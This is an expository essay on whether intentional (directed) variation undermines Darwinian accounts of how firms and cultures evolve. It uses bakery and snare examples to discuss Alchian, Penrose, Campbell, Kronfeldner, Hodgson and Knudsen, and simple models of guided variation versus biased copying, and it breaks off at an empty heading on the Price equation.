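# Intentional and blind variation in the evolution of firms and cultures

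## What makes variation blind or directed

Evolutionary theories of the economy and of culture use Darwin's outline to explain how populations of firms, tools and customs change. The members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds become more common because they survive or multiply better. In organisms, new differences come from genetic mutation, which is blind in the sense that it occurs regardless of what the organism needs. But people who run a firm or practise a craft often change what they do because they expect to gain by it. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this undermines the comparison with biology, and about how planning affects selection.

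### Alchian and Penrose

In economics the argument goes back to two papers from the early 1950s. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) criticised the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap, so a manager can't simply pick the most profitable action. The market can still select among firms, because only those that make a profit survive, whatever reasoning led to it. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

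Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago, each taking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where cars will still be moving later, although no driver chose with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes too, even though no driver has changed course. The survivors may seem to have adapted to their environment when, as Alchian put it, the environment "has adopted them". Long survival is also weak evidence of foresight, because it can happen by chance. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the loser again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

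Edith Penrose, later well known for a theory of how firms grow, attacked biological analogies for firms in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, finds two objections in the article. The first was that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and Penrose thought that firms and organisms do not, because entrepreneurs deliberately seek profit. Calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas anyone can understand it as an attempt to do something. The second objection was political. Penrose worried that people stop asking about decisions, ethics and public policy if the growth of firms looks like a law of nature. Levallois argues that later readers ignored this objection. Penrose later softened her view, and by 1995 she was praising the growth of evolutionary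 thinking in economics.

The first objection is less damaging to Alchian than it looks, because he said outright that purposeful behaviour exists. He used the random travellers as an extreme case to which imitation and trial and error could then be added. Penrose's test for analogies also assumes that economists are borrowing from biology, whereas Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* treats variation and selection as a general form of explanation that was first found in biology. Alchian and Penrose were largely answering different questions, since he asked which firms last and she asked why firms do new things.

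Alchian and Penrose do conflict on one point. Alchian held that people who act on the best available evidence will still disagree when the future is uncertain, so their actions, taken together, may be indistinguishable from a set chosen at random. If he is right, the motives Penrose insisted on are real but don't change the range of actions from which the market selects. His claim is a factual one that could hold in some industries and not others.

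### Variation, inheritance and selection

Two invented cases help explain the basic terms. In one, twenty bakeries in a town compete for the same customers. In the other, hunters make snares and teach the craft to the young. The second resembles an example of Darwin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* includes a passage in which he imagines a clever member of a tribe inventing a new snare or weapon, which the others copy out of plain self-interest.

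Variation is the differences among members of the population, such as recipes and opening hours in the town, or knots and cords among the hunters. Inheritance is whatever makes later members resemble earlier ones. A bakery keeps its recipe from year to year and uses it in any second shop it opens, and an apprentice ties the same knot as the teacher. Darwin's explanation requires this resemblance but works whatever its cause. Selection is the change in the population's make-up that results when some variants survive, grow or attract imitators more than others.

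Routines, or regular ways of doing things, are most of what a firm keeps and most of what its rivals copy. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built their 1982 model of competing firms around them. Pricing is an example. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, recalls Robert Hall and Charles Hitch's 1939 finding that business people set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full costs of production, not by the marginal calculations in economics textbooks. Alchian saw such conventional mark-ups as imitations of past success that had become rules. Suppose one of the bakeries always adds 40 per cent to the cost of a loaf. The rule outlasts the person who thought of it because new staff learn it. It spreads when the bakery opens branches or a rival adopts it. It can disappear because the bakery closes or because the bakery stays open and drops it, and the two are easy to confuse in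 the records.

Customers see the bread and its price, but not the rule behind them. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, stress that selection among firms acts on results such as sales, costs and profits, and affects routines only through them. A sound routine can therefore disappear when a badly located shop fails. A stable routine can also produce unstable results, as when a bakery routinely tries a new loaf every month.

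Copying also complicates the craft case because people learn from many others besides their parents. In the nineteenth century, Italian women went from having about five children on average to about two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman attributed the fall to women learning from their peers and their mothers' generation. The preference for small families spread even though people who held it had fewer children. Whom people copy matters too. In fieldwork in Fiji, Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found that a person's perceived success in one activity, such as growing yams, predicted whether others would ask their advice about another, such as fishing. Similarly, a mediocre snare could spread because a famous hunter uses it.

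Three questions need separate answers: where new variants come from, what gets passed on, and what determines which variants spread. William James thought in 1880 that Darwin's great step was to separate the causes of variation from the causes of selection. James accepted people of genius without trying to explain them, as Darwin had accepted spontaneous variations, and held that society then adopts or rejects them.

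Intention can enter at any of the three places. A baker designs a loaf to please local customers. A snare maker improves a knot and teaches the improved version, which is one thing people mean when they call cultural change "Lamarckian". A rival baker chooses whose recipe to copy. Blindness concerns only the origin of variants, so the rival's choice makes a recipe's spread deliberate but doesn't change how blind or directed its origin was.

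### Blindness without randomness

The psychologist Donald Campbell brought the word "blind" into this debate in 1960, when he described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention. He defined variation as blind when a correct trial is no more likely than an incorrect one, and no more likely at one point in a series of trials than at another. Herbert Simon disagreed in 1969, arguing that trial and error by people and organisations is not completely blind.

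The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, objects to the definition itself because it suggests that good and bad variants must be equally probable. For mutation to count as blind, biologists require only that an organism's need for a helpful mutation does not raise the chance that one will occur, as Mesoudi (2011) explains in *Cultural Evolution*. Kronfeldner uses a formal version of this criterion by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that variant A turns into variant a, *v* the probability of the reverse change, and *w* fitness. Mutation towards a is directed if *u* > *v* because *w*(a) > *w*(A); *u* > *v* alone is not enough.

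Variation can be far from random and still be blind, as the bakeries show. One town is dry and the other is damp, and bakeries in both use either ordinary dough (A) or wet dough (a). Because the measuring jug tends to pour too much water, a bakery that uses ordinary dough has a 9 per cent chance each month of slipping into the wet recipe, while a bakery that uses wet dough has a 1 per cent chance of slipping back. Wet dough makes better bread in the dry town and worse bread in the damp one. In the dry town, the helpful slip is therefore nine times as likely as the harmful one, so Campbell's wording, read strictly, would not count it as blind. But the slips are blind, because the jug pours the same way in both towns, whichever recipe works better there.

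Variation is directed when the bakers taste their bread and adjust the recipe. In the dry town they move towards wetter dough and in the damp town towards drier dough, so the variants they are likely to try depend on what is useful in each place. A researcher can tell directed from blind variation by changing what would be useful and checking whether the mix of new variants changes too. A skewed mix alone does not show that variation is directed, because equipment and habit also limit what anyone can try. A bakery without a cold room, for example, will not stumble on slow-risen dough in either town.

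*Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) describes a related test that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück ran on bacteria in 1943. They let many separate colonies breed and then exposed each one to a virus. Some colonies had many resistant mutants and others had few, as expected if the mutants had appeared by chance before the exposure. If resistance had arisen in response to the virus, all colonies should have shown similar amounts of it. Later work found, however, that starved *E. coli* cells mutate faster, which makes both helpful and harmful mutations more likely. A bakery close to bankruptcy might similarly try more new recipes without a larger share of them being good.

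Variation can also be thoroughly planned and still be blind. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required randomness and counted systematic search among the blind procedures. Suppose a baker doesn't know which oven temperature is best and works upward five degrees at a time. The baker is following a strict plan, but the right setting is no more likely to come next than a wrong one.

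People can also change things deliberately and still misjudge what buyers want. Thomas Edison, despite his great expertise, meant the phonograph of 1877 primarily for recording dictation in offices and actively opposed using it for music, which became its main function. If bakers' deliberate changes turn out well no more often than their accidental ones, their variation is not directed in any sense that matters for market success.

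Alchian argued that such misses should be expected because trial and error leads to the best available position only if people can tell success from failure and every step on the way is an improvement. A short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the heap, because it might have to climb down first. In a changing environment, people cannot tell success from failure because last year's result is no longer comparable with this year's.

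Most of what people do is neither purely blind nor perfectly aimed, and Simonton and Kronfeldner disagree about how to describe these intermediate cases. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the thinker does not know in advance whether the idea is any good. Simonton builds on this by defining sightedness as the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the initial chance that the idea comes up, its usefulness, and the thinker's advance knowledge of that usefulness. Creativity is usefulness multiplied by one minus the initial chance and by one minus the advance knowledge. An idea with an initial chance of 0.5, full usefulness and advance knowledge of 0.5 scores 0.25 on both scales, so it is equally guided and blind. Kronfeldner allows degrees of direction but not of blindness, so an idea counts as directed if the factors that will decide whether it is kept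 have any influence on its appearance. August Kekulé's idea that the benzene molecule is a ring counts as directed, for example, because his knowledge of chemistry both helped to suggest it and was used to test it.

Kronfeldner thinks the two camps largely agree about the facts, and that seems right. But the biologists' usage is easier to apply to firms and crafts, because an outsider can count how often new recipes appear and how often they succeed, while Simonton's numbers describe what is in one person's head.

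Under either usage, directed variation is compatible with an evolutionary account. Mesoudi remarks that critics who say culture cannot evolve because people plan tend to confuse foresight with clairvoyance. Ordinary planners are often wrong, so some selection still takes place, whereas a clairvoyant would get everything right at once and leave nothing to select. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both the view that directed variation rules out cultural evolution and the view that cultural variation is blind.

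### What intention could do to selection

Alchian wrote that how common a practice becomes depends on the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Under blind variation, the first probability does not depend on the second. Well-aimed intention makes people more likely to try the practices that are more likely to survive, and this might affect selection in three ways.

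Planning might speed up selection. Suppose one in ten unplanned recipes beats the existing loaf, but three in ten planned ones do. The town then has more good recipes for customers to reward and rivals to copy. Planned changes would succeed more often than unplanned ones, and the average loaf would improve sooner than in a similar town without planners. Much of the improvement would come from better bakeries expanding while worse ones shrank or closed.

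The same skill might weaken selection instead. If every bakery corrects its own bread by tasting, the loaves end up much alike, and closures come to depend on rents and luck. Levinthal and Posen describe another way selection can weaken. A firm that is still changing may have poor results now and excellent ones later, so a market that selects on current results can remove the wrong firms. Off-line evaluation, which means judging an alternative by thought or with a model before trying it, lowers this risk by removing the worst ideas before they reach customers. Where intention has weakened selection, firms should perform about equally well, or their rankings should change from year to year, and a bakery's original recipe should be a poor predictor of its survival.

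Intention could also produce all of the change, with selection playing no part. Alchian described the opposite case, in which wages rise but no firm changes its workforce. Firms that use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive and the average ratio of labour to capital falls. Suppose instead that every firm deliberately cuts its ratio and none closes. The averages before and after could be the same in both cases, so only a record that follows each firm can distinguish them. In the second case, the whole change happens inside firms and would remain if every closure and act of copying were removed from the record. Mesoudi (2021) describes a counterpart in culture, where people alter what they learn in consistent directions. For example, snares would improve in this way if each learner retied the knot a little tighter, without one kind of snare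 displacing another.

The strength of selection may also differ between traits in the same population. Tasting can make the town's loaves so similar that customers no longer choose between recipes, while the bakeries still differ in how quickly they notice a bad batch. Selection may then act weakly on recipes but strongly on the habit of tasting.

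## Whether deliberate change makes evolution Lamarckian

Nelson and Winter called their 1982 theory of competing firms "unabashedly Lamarckian". The word refers to Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, a French naturalist who published a theory of evolution in 1809. Lamarck held that animals strengthen the organs they use and that their young inherit the gain. In the usual example, giraffes stretch their necks to reach high leaves and so have longer-necked calves. Biologists largely gave up this idea after August Weismann's work in the 1890s, because they knew of no way for a change in the body to reach the hereditary material in egg and sperm cells. Social scientists kept using the word, and in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) name Herbert Simon, Friedrich Hayek, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson among those who have applied it to social change.

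Nelson and Winter meant two things by calling their theory Lamarckian. First, firms pass on what they have learned, since a firm that improves a routine this year uses and copies the improved version next year. Second, new variation tends to appear when a firm is in trouble, because firms in their models keep their routines while profits are satisfactory and search for better ones when profits fall. Selection still operates under both claims, as the more profitable firms grow at the expense of the rest. The second claim does not require directed variation, since a failing firm, like the starved bacteria, could try more things without choosing them any better. Nelson and Winter's firms have an advantage over the bacteria because they compare a new technique with the old one before they adopt it.

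### Three senses of the word

Kronfeldner, in *Is cultural evolution Lamarckian?* (2007), separates three ideas that the label "Lamarckian" combines: the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the transformation of a whole population, and directed change. One of the twenty bakeries can serve as a test. Its customers complain that its loaf is stale by evening. The baker tries several doughs, chooses one that rises overnight, and rewrites the shop's recipe. Sales grow, the bakery opens a second shop, and some rivals start selling overnight loaves too.

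The second shop starts with the improved recipe, so it seems to inherit something that the firm acquired. Whether it does depends on which part of a bakery corresponds to the genes. If the recipe does, and the loaf is the characteristic, then experience with loaves has altered the recipe and the second shop has received the altered version. Someone who looks only at recipes will see a mutation followed by ordinary heredity. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, whose view Hodgson and Knudsen discuss, distinguished between copying a product and copying the instructions for it, and thought that only copying the product leaves room for Lamarckian inheritance. A rival who works backwards from the loaf may reproduce a scorched crust caused by a faulty oven, which a rival who has the recipe would not copy.

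In a transformational process, every member of the population changes in the same way, and differences between members play no part. In a variational process, some kinds of member become more common than others. Suppose that twelve of the twenty bakeries end up selling overnight loaves. If all twelve heard the same complaints and each reformed its own bread, the change was close to transformational. If the first bakery opened eleven more shops while others closed, the change was variational. Imitation fits both descriptions. When a rival drops its old recipe for the new one, the firm itself has changed, but within the population of recipes, one variant has displaced another.

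The redesign was directed, because the complaints made a longer-lasting loaf more likely to appear. Lamarck's own idea was stronger, and Kronfeldner describes it as a complete coupling between the causes of new variants and the causes of their success. In the notation used earlier, *u* = 1 whenever *w*(a) > *w*(A), so every ordinary organism becomes the better kind, leaving no difference between them for selection to act on. The baker's coupling was only partial, since some doughs had to be discarded. Partial coupling can't by itself make a theory un-Darwinian, since Darwin himself relied on some directed variation.

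Kronfeldner concludes that a population can be variational, and in that sense Darwinian, even if its members inherit acquired characteristics and change in directed ways. Nelson and Winter's theory describes populations of this kind. "Lamarckian" also has older meanings. Many people associate it with will or purpose, though Hodgson and Knudsen trace that association to Georges Cuvier, a hostile critic of Lamarck. Tang (2017), in *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*, counts six meanings in the literature, including progress towards perfection and growth in complexity. Calling culture Lamarckian without specifying the meaning could therefore mean any of six things, only some of which are true of the bakery.

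### Hodgson and Knudsen's case against the label

The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen use "Lamarckian" only for the inheritance of acquired characteristics, and argue that even in this sense it describes society badly. They first distinguish inheritance from infection. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, a 2011 note, Hodgson gives the example of a dog that acquires fleas and passes some to another dog, which no biologist would count as Lamarckian inheritance.

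Hodgson and Knudsen say that excluding such cases requires distinguishing an organism's instructions from the body that develops according to them. The philosopher David Hull's terms "replicator" and "interactor" extend this distinction beyond biology. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through successive copies. An interactor functions as a single unit in its environment, and how well it does affects which replicators leave more copies.

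For inheritance to be Lamarckian, then, something that happens to the interactor must alter its own replicator, and the altered replicator must pass to the next generation. Stretching its neck would have to change a giraffe's genes so that its calf had a stronger tendency to grow a long neck. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that the calf could not be born with a neck as long as its mother's, because it would not fit in the womb.

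Hodgson and Knudsen next look for replicators in society. If ideas are the replicators, then, as Hull objected, someone who picks up an idea has acquired the counterpart of a gene, and passing it on is ordinary replication. Hodgson and Knudsen prefer habits and routines, which they treat as dispositions to act in a certain way in certain situations. People cannot copy a disposition directly, so they copy behaviour and form their own habit by repeating it. Suppose a baker starts to fold the dough differently and with practice this becomes second nature. The change from behaviour to habit is the Lamarckian step. But an apprentice who copies the folding could have done so even if the baker had never formed the habit. Hodgson therefore calls the step a "causal cul-de-sac" and describes the label "Lamarckian" as misleading rather than strictly wrong.

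This argument works better for apprentices and rivals than for branches of the same firm. Even for apprentices it is slightly oversimplified, because a baker who folded the dough in the new way only once would give others little chance to learn it. When the bakery opens its second shop, the staff there receive the rewritten recipe. Experience altered the instructions and the firm then passed them on, which satisfies both of Hodgson and Knudsen's steps. They correctly class the copying of written procedures as the inheritance of replicators, but experience still played a part in rewriting the procedure. They also accept that firms can change their own routines, as firms do in Nelson and Winter's models.

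Their complaint that the word "Lamarckian" is used carelessly is harder to answer. Researchers on organisations have long disagreed about whether industries change because firms adapt or because new firms replace old ones, and they often call the first view Lamarckian and the second Darwinian. Adaptation within a single firm involves no inheritance from one firm to another, so calling it Lamarckian adds nothing.

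Hodgson and Knudsen's last point does not depend on what the replicators are. If animals passed on everything they acquired, calves would inherit their parents' rheumatism and failing eyesight. Most accidental changes to a body are injuries, so a species with Lamarckian inheritance would need some filter to stop injuries from being passed on, and only natural selection could plausibly provide it. Rapid feedback would also be dangerous. A bakery that rewrote its recipe after every slow day would soon lose what it had learned in earlier years.

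Firms do have another filter, because people judge which changes to pass on. The baker hands on the overnight recipe but not the trick for coping with a broken oven door. Hodgson and Knudsen would answer that the capacity to judge must itself have evolved by selection. That may well be right, but it explains how the capacity arose, and leaves open how much of today's filtering the market does and how much the baker does.

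### Generalised Darwinism and its critics

Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) replace the Lamarckian label with a Darwinian one in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*. They argue that Darwin's principles of variation, inheritance and selection are needed to explain the evolution of any population whose members differ, compete for locally scarce resources, can perish, and can keep and pass on solutions to their problems. The claim is about what firms and species have in common, and does not require firms to contain anything like DNA.

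Intentions fit into this scheme because they have causes too. The economist John Commons argued that institutions evolve by "artificial" selection, as farm animals do when a breeder picks the parents. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that the breeder's aims also need explaining, and that societies that choose their institutions still compete with one another.

Ulrich Witt, another evolutionary economist, has objected that economies transform themselves from within, as people create novelties that spread by learning. He regards self-organisation, the emergence of order without a designer, as the better general account. Hodgson and Knudsen answer that self-organisation can explain how an order arises but not why one order outlasts another. They point out that Stuart Kauffman, a leading theorist of self-organisation in biology, wanted to combine it with natural selection rather than replace selection.

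Aldrich, Hodgson, Hull and colleagues (2008), in *In defence of generalized Darwinism*, use the Price equation to reply to Witt on the spread of novelties. The equation splits the change in a population's average into a part that arises because members with some property do better and a part that arises because the members themselves change. They say Witt's view amounts to claiming that the second part is larger, which is possible but can only be settled by evidence. This is a fair reply, but it shows how little their principles commit them to, since generalised Darwinism would still stand if 99 per cent of the change in an industry took place inside its firms. They add, crediting Pavel Pelikan, that useless novelties could not be removed without selection. Yet a bakery can drop an unpopular loaf and stay in business, which is selection among loaves but not among bakeries.

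In 2006 Guido Buenstorf questioned whether Hodgson and Knudsen's framework is useful. He argued that making the copying of routines look like biological inheritance requires leaving out details that matter for understanding industries. An employee who leaves to open a rival bakery, for instance, may take some routines with her, deliberately reverse others, and owe much of her success to knowing the suppliers. Calling this "replication" doesn't show which of these mattered. Hodgson and Knudsen had already granted that their principles never suffice alone. Natural selection doesn't explain by itself why some birds are dull and others colourful, so biologists have to add camouflage in one case and competition for mates in the other. This shows that the framework is consistent with detailed work, but only a study that used it to find something could settle Buenstorf's doubt about whether it helps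 with that work.

Tang, a political scientist, rejects both labels in favour of "generalised evolutionism". He argues that even biology has moved beyond strict neo-Darwinism. Diet or stress can leave chemical marks on an organism's DNA that change the activity of its genes without changing their sequence, and offspring inherit some of these marks. Beavers also inherit dams. These cases count against the doctrine that organisms inherit only genes. They count less against Hodgson and Knudsen, who separate Darwinism from the denial that acquired characteristics can be inherited, which they call "Weismannism". The biological findings also make acquired inheritance unlikely to be what sets human culture apart, since it occurs in other species too. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* compares human culture with animal cultures and with this kind of biological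 inheritance. It considers both acquired inheritance and non-random variation as explanations of culture's adaptive power, but favours culture's open-ended scope.

Tang's attack on the distinction between replicators and interactors is more serious, because Hodgson and Knudsen's case against the Lamarckian label depends on it. A young beaver inherits a dam, although no beaver carried the dam in its body. Similarly, someone who buys an old bakery inherits its brick oven, which shapes the bread whatever recipe the new owner uses. Hodgson and Knudsen challenge anyone who drops the distinction to say how inheritance differs from catching a cold. Tang instead distinguishes information from its expression, which is a similar distinction but does not require whoever expresses the information to also carry it.

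Tang also thinks that Lamarck and Darwin put the same three components in a different order. In Darwin's order, variants arise and the environment then selects among them, while in Lamarck's the environment acts first and prompts suitable variants. Tang considers Lamarck's order valid in society and perhaps the more powerful of the two. The bakery went through both, since complaints came before the new dough and customers then decided whether the new loaf would sell.

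### Whether foresight rules out evolution

Some critics reject every evolutionary account of culture because people plan. In Mesoudi's summary, they argue that evolution is blind and culture is not, so culture does not evolve. He quotes, among others, the anthropologist Christopher Hallpike, who called social invention purposeful, and the psychologist Nick Chater, who wrote of "sighted watchmakers". Their conclusion follows only if evolution can never involve foresight.

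Mesoudi answers that organisms already have limited foresight. Rats that fall ill readily learn to avoid a taste or smell, but not a sight or sound, which makes sense because food is the most likely cause of a stomach upset. Honey bees learn to recognise flowers by odour first, then colour, then shape. Odour is the most reliable cue in the wild, since the light affects colour and wind can change a flower's shape. Blind genetic evolution produced these biases, which make an animal more likely to learn something useful. Foresight can thus arise in an evolving population without any exception to Darwin's principles.

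Mesoudi also collects evidence that human foresight is too limited to make selection unnecessary. People underestimate how long their tasks will take. They prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, but reverse the preference when both rewards are delayed by the same amount. Accidents contributed to the discovery of penicillin, X-rays, Teflon and vaccination. Thomas Edison's notebooks are a partial exception, because they record a few general strategies that raised his chances of success, such as pursuing several lines of work at once and reusing components. Mesoudi compares these strategies to the biases of the bees.

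Mesoudi admits that this evidence is weak, because researchers can pick inventors who stumbled or inventors who did not, depending on what they want to show. He suggests assembling a database of inventions without regard to either conclusion, and building models whose agents range from blind to clairvoyant. He also thinks that the use of methods from biology, such as the reconstruction of family trees, to study languages and artefacts shifts the burden of proof to the critics. This argument proves less than he hopes, because a family tree of tools requires only that later tools descend from earlier ones with changes, even if a designer planned every change.

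The earlier article stresses how poor foresight is. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both extremes. In it, Mesoudi also argues against fellow evolutionists who insist that only selection among random variants gives culture a direction, and he asks for more attention to the other sources. This position is better because an evolutionary account does not need human foresight to be bad, so it has no reason to play down cases in which foresight was good.

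### Foresight as stored selection

In a 1974 essay, Campbell addressed the problem of foresight by describing perception, memory and thought as vicarious selectors, meaning stand-ins for selection by the environment. An animal that sees a cliff can avoid it without first falling off. Likewise, a baker who presses a thumb into the dough and throws out a bad batch spares the shop a day of poor sales. Campbell held that such shortcuts are themselves products of earlier variation and selection, and that trials are blind when they go beyond what those shortcuts have already captured. Hodgson and Knudsen cite a 1987 version, in which he argued that foresight can be effective only if it rests on tried and tested knowledge, so genuine novelties are always launched blind.

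Campbell's account of where reliable foresight comes from implies that people should foresee well in conditions like those in which they or their predecessors learned, and less well as conditions differ more. A baker who learned to judge wheat dough by thumb, for example, should judge it well but misjudge rye. Researchers could test this by comparing forecasts for familiar and unfamiliar products. If people predicted equally well in both cases, that would count against Campbell's account.

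Past selection does not make present variation blind. Kronfeldner distinguishes a bias left over from past selection from true coupling, in which present conditions make useful variants more likely. A baker can use a skill retained through past selection to change next month's bread in response to this month's complaints, so past selection provides the means of directing variation. Kronfeldner rejects three arguments for reconciling guided thought with blind variation as trivial, confused or unsupported by evidence.

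Campbell's account also explains little about how far foresight reaches. A baker who has learned some chemistry can predict the effect of an ingredient that nobody has put in bread. Campbell could reply that selection once tested the chemistry too, and trace the human capacity for chemistry back to natural selection. This regress ends, so it is sound as history, but each step explains where a selector came from, not how many untried cases it covers. His conclusion that genuine novelties are always blind is also too strong, because most novelties are partly familiar. A baker may not know whether an overnight loaf will sell, but still know that leaving out the salt would ruin it.

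### Degrees of sightedness and Darwinian spaces

If variation can be partly directed, a division between blind and sighted processes is too coarse. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, places processes on a continuum of sightedness, from blind genetic mutation to fully instructed change. Dietrich cites problem-solving experiments with experts and novices. The experts' first guesses already reflect the kind of problem they face, so their ideas do not arise independently of what will work. Sightedness varies from one activity to another, so culture as a whole has no single position on the continuum.

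Whether deliberate change is called Darwinian or Lamarckian then depends on where one divides the scale of coupling. Nearly all of it is Lamarckian if "Darwinian" is reserved for zero coupling, and Darwinian if "Lamarckian" is reserved for complete coupling. Dietrich treats the choice as a matter of temperament, since some people like to lump things together and others like to split them. He suggests waste as a practical sign that variation and selection are at work, because a process with complete foresight would produce no unsold paintings or false theories.

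Dietrich also makes the stronger claim that the difference between variational and transformational change reduces to sightedness, so that a population looks more transformational as its members see further. The bakery example suggests otherwise. If only one baker can foresee what customers will want, that bakery expands while others close, so highly sighted variation produces a thoroughly variational pattern. If the only mill in town changes its flour, every loaf changes in the same way, although nobody was aiming at better bread. Sightedness and transformation increase together only when foresight is widely shared and leads everyone to the same answer. Kronfeldner therefore seems right to distinguish directed change from transformation.

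The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had already treated Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he describes populations by several measurable features and treats each as an axis of a space. Three of these are the fidelity of heredity (how closely offspring resemble their parents), continuity (the extent to which small differences in character make only small differences to fitness), and the extent to which differences in reproduction depend on members' intrinsic character rather than on luck or location. He also considers how much variation there is and how strongly members compete. Clear cases of Darwinian evolution lie where the first three features are all high. Marginal cases lie further out, with no sharp line between the two. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have since applied this approach to AI.

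Deliberate change can move the bakeries through this space in several directions. If each baker copies the most successful neighbour exactly, fidelity is high and every recipe has an identifiable parent. If each baker blends hints from ten rivals with ideas of her own, fidelity falls and it may be impossible to trace a recipe's descent. If tasting has made all the loaves alike, a bakery's intrinsic character has less effect on whether it closes. The second and third cases make the population less Darwinian in different respects, but none of the three has to make it Lamarckian.

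Godfrey-Smith's scheme thus turns an argument about a label into several factual questions. It doesn't provide an overall score, since there is no agreed way to weigh a loss of fidelity against a gain in continuity. The axes just described also don't measure how often planned changes succeed, so a study of intention would have to add sightedness as another axis.

### From definitions to measurement

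Conceptual analysis can show that planning does not exclude selection, and that selection does not exclude the inheritance of acquired characteristics. It can't determine how much of the change in a given trade came from each. The rate at which a change spreads is poor evidence of this too. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, describes the S-shaped curve by which a new idea gains acceptance, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last doubters accept it. The spread of overnight loaves could follow such a curve because bakers copied a successful rival, or because each baker independently worked out the same improvement at a different time. Nettle separates cultural Darwinism from the broader attempt to understand how cultures change at the level of populations. An S-shaped curve is something for that broader project to explain, but it doesn't show that the Darwinian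 explanation is correct.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, also finds that in cultural data generally, selection is hard to distinguish from consistent changes made by learners. He suggests using detailed histories and laboratory experiments to separate the two processes, and formal models to predict what each would produce.

Researchers must decide what to count before they begin any such study. Each rival that adopted the overnight loaf is recorded as a firm that learned if they count firms, but as the selection of one variant over another if they count recipes. Two researchers could therefore agree about every event in the town and still attribute very different shares of the change to selection.

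## Equations that separate learning from selection

An equation can show how much of a change in a population of firms or recipes is due to learning and how much is due to selection. The equations for culture date from the 1970s and 1980s, when Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the mathematics of population genetics to things that people learn from one another. Mesoudi (2017), in *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel*, compares the processes in these models with those of genetic evolution. Random copying errors correspond to mutation, and a preference for copying effective tools corresponds to natural selection. Guided variation, in which people improve what they have learned before passing it on, has no genetic counterpart.

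### Guided variation and biased copying

Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) covers guided variation and biased transmission in separate chapters. Under guided variation, a baker learns a recipe from whoever is at hand, improves it through experience, and teaches the improved version to an apprentice. Recipes can improve this way even if nobody prefers good teachers to bad ones. Under biased transmission, bakers don't improve recipes themselves, but they are more likely to adopt a better recipe they come across than a worse one.

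A simplified model needs only two practices. Suppose that a region has many bakeries, that some let their dough rise for two hours and others overnight, and that the overnight rise is better. Let *p* be the share of bakeries that use the overnight rise now, and *p′* the share a month later. Under guided variation, each bakery that still uses the short rise has a chance *g* of finding the better one through its own trials. These bakeries make up a share 1 − *p* of the total, so

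*p′* = *p* + *g*(1 − *p*).

Under biased copying, each short-rise bakery looks at one other bakery at random. With probability *p* it sees an overnight rise, and it then switches with probability *B*, so

*p′* = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*).

*Model 2* and *Model 3*, two chapters of the tutorial *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025), derive the same equations and call the processes "biased mutation" and "biased transmission". If bakeries sometimes copy the worse practice too, *B* is the rate of switching to the better practice minus the rate of switching to the worse one. According to *Chapter 3 Biased transmission*, a population that copies the better trait 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent of the time follows the same path as one with rates of 10 per cent and zero, but with a little more noise.

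With *g* and *B* both at 0.1, one month brings these changes:

| Share now | After guided variation | After biased copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.909 |

Guided variation is fastest at the start, when most bakeries still have something to learn. Biased copying is slow at both ends, because there are few bakeries to copy when the overnight rise is rare and few left to adopt it when it is common. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the practice in the population, which is largest when half the bakeries use each method and zero when they all use the same one. Biased copying therefore needs existing variety, and it cannot spread the overnight rise if no bakery has tried it. Guided variation can start from a share of zero because each bakery relies on its own trials.

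Guided variation can be much faster than biased copying. From a starting share of 0.01, it reaches half the bakeries in seven months, while biased copying takes about 48. Its curve is shaped like an *r*, steep at first and then flat, while biased copying produces the S-shaped curve that is common in records of how innovations spread. *Model 3* gives the example of postage stamps in 37 countries, and attributes their spread to copying because so many countries are unlikely to have invented stamps separately within a few years. That is a good reason to infer copying, but it has little to do with the S-shaped curve, which individual learning can sometimes produce too.

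In practice bakers both experiment and copy. Suppose *g* is only 0.01 and *B* is 0.1, and nobody yet uses the overnight rise. Copying alone would never start, and learning alone would take 69 months to reach half the bakeries. Together they take 24 months. Learning contributes more than copying until the share reaches *g*/*B*, or one bakery in ten, and copying contributes more after that. A small amount of directed variation can thus greatly speed up selection by providing the first good examples to copy.

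### The Price equation

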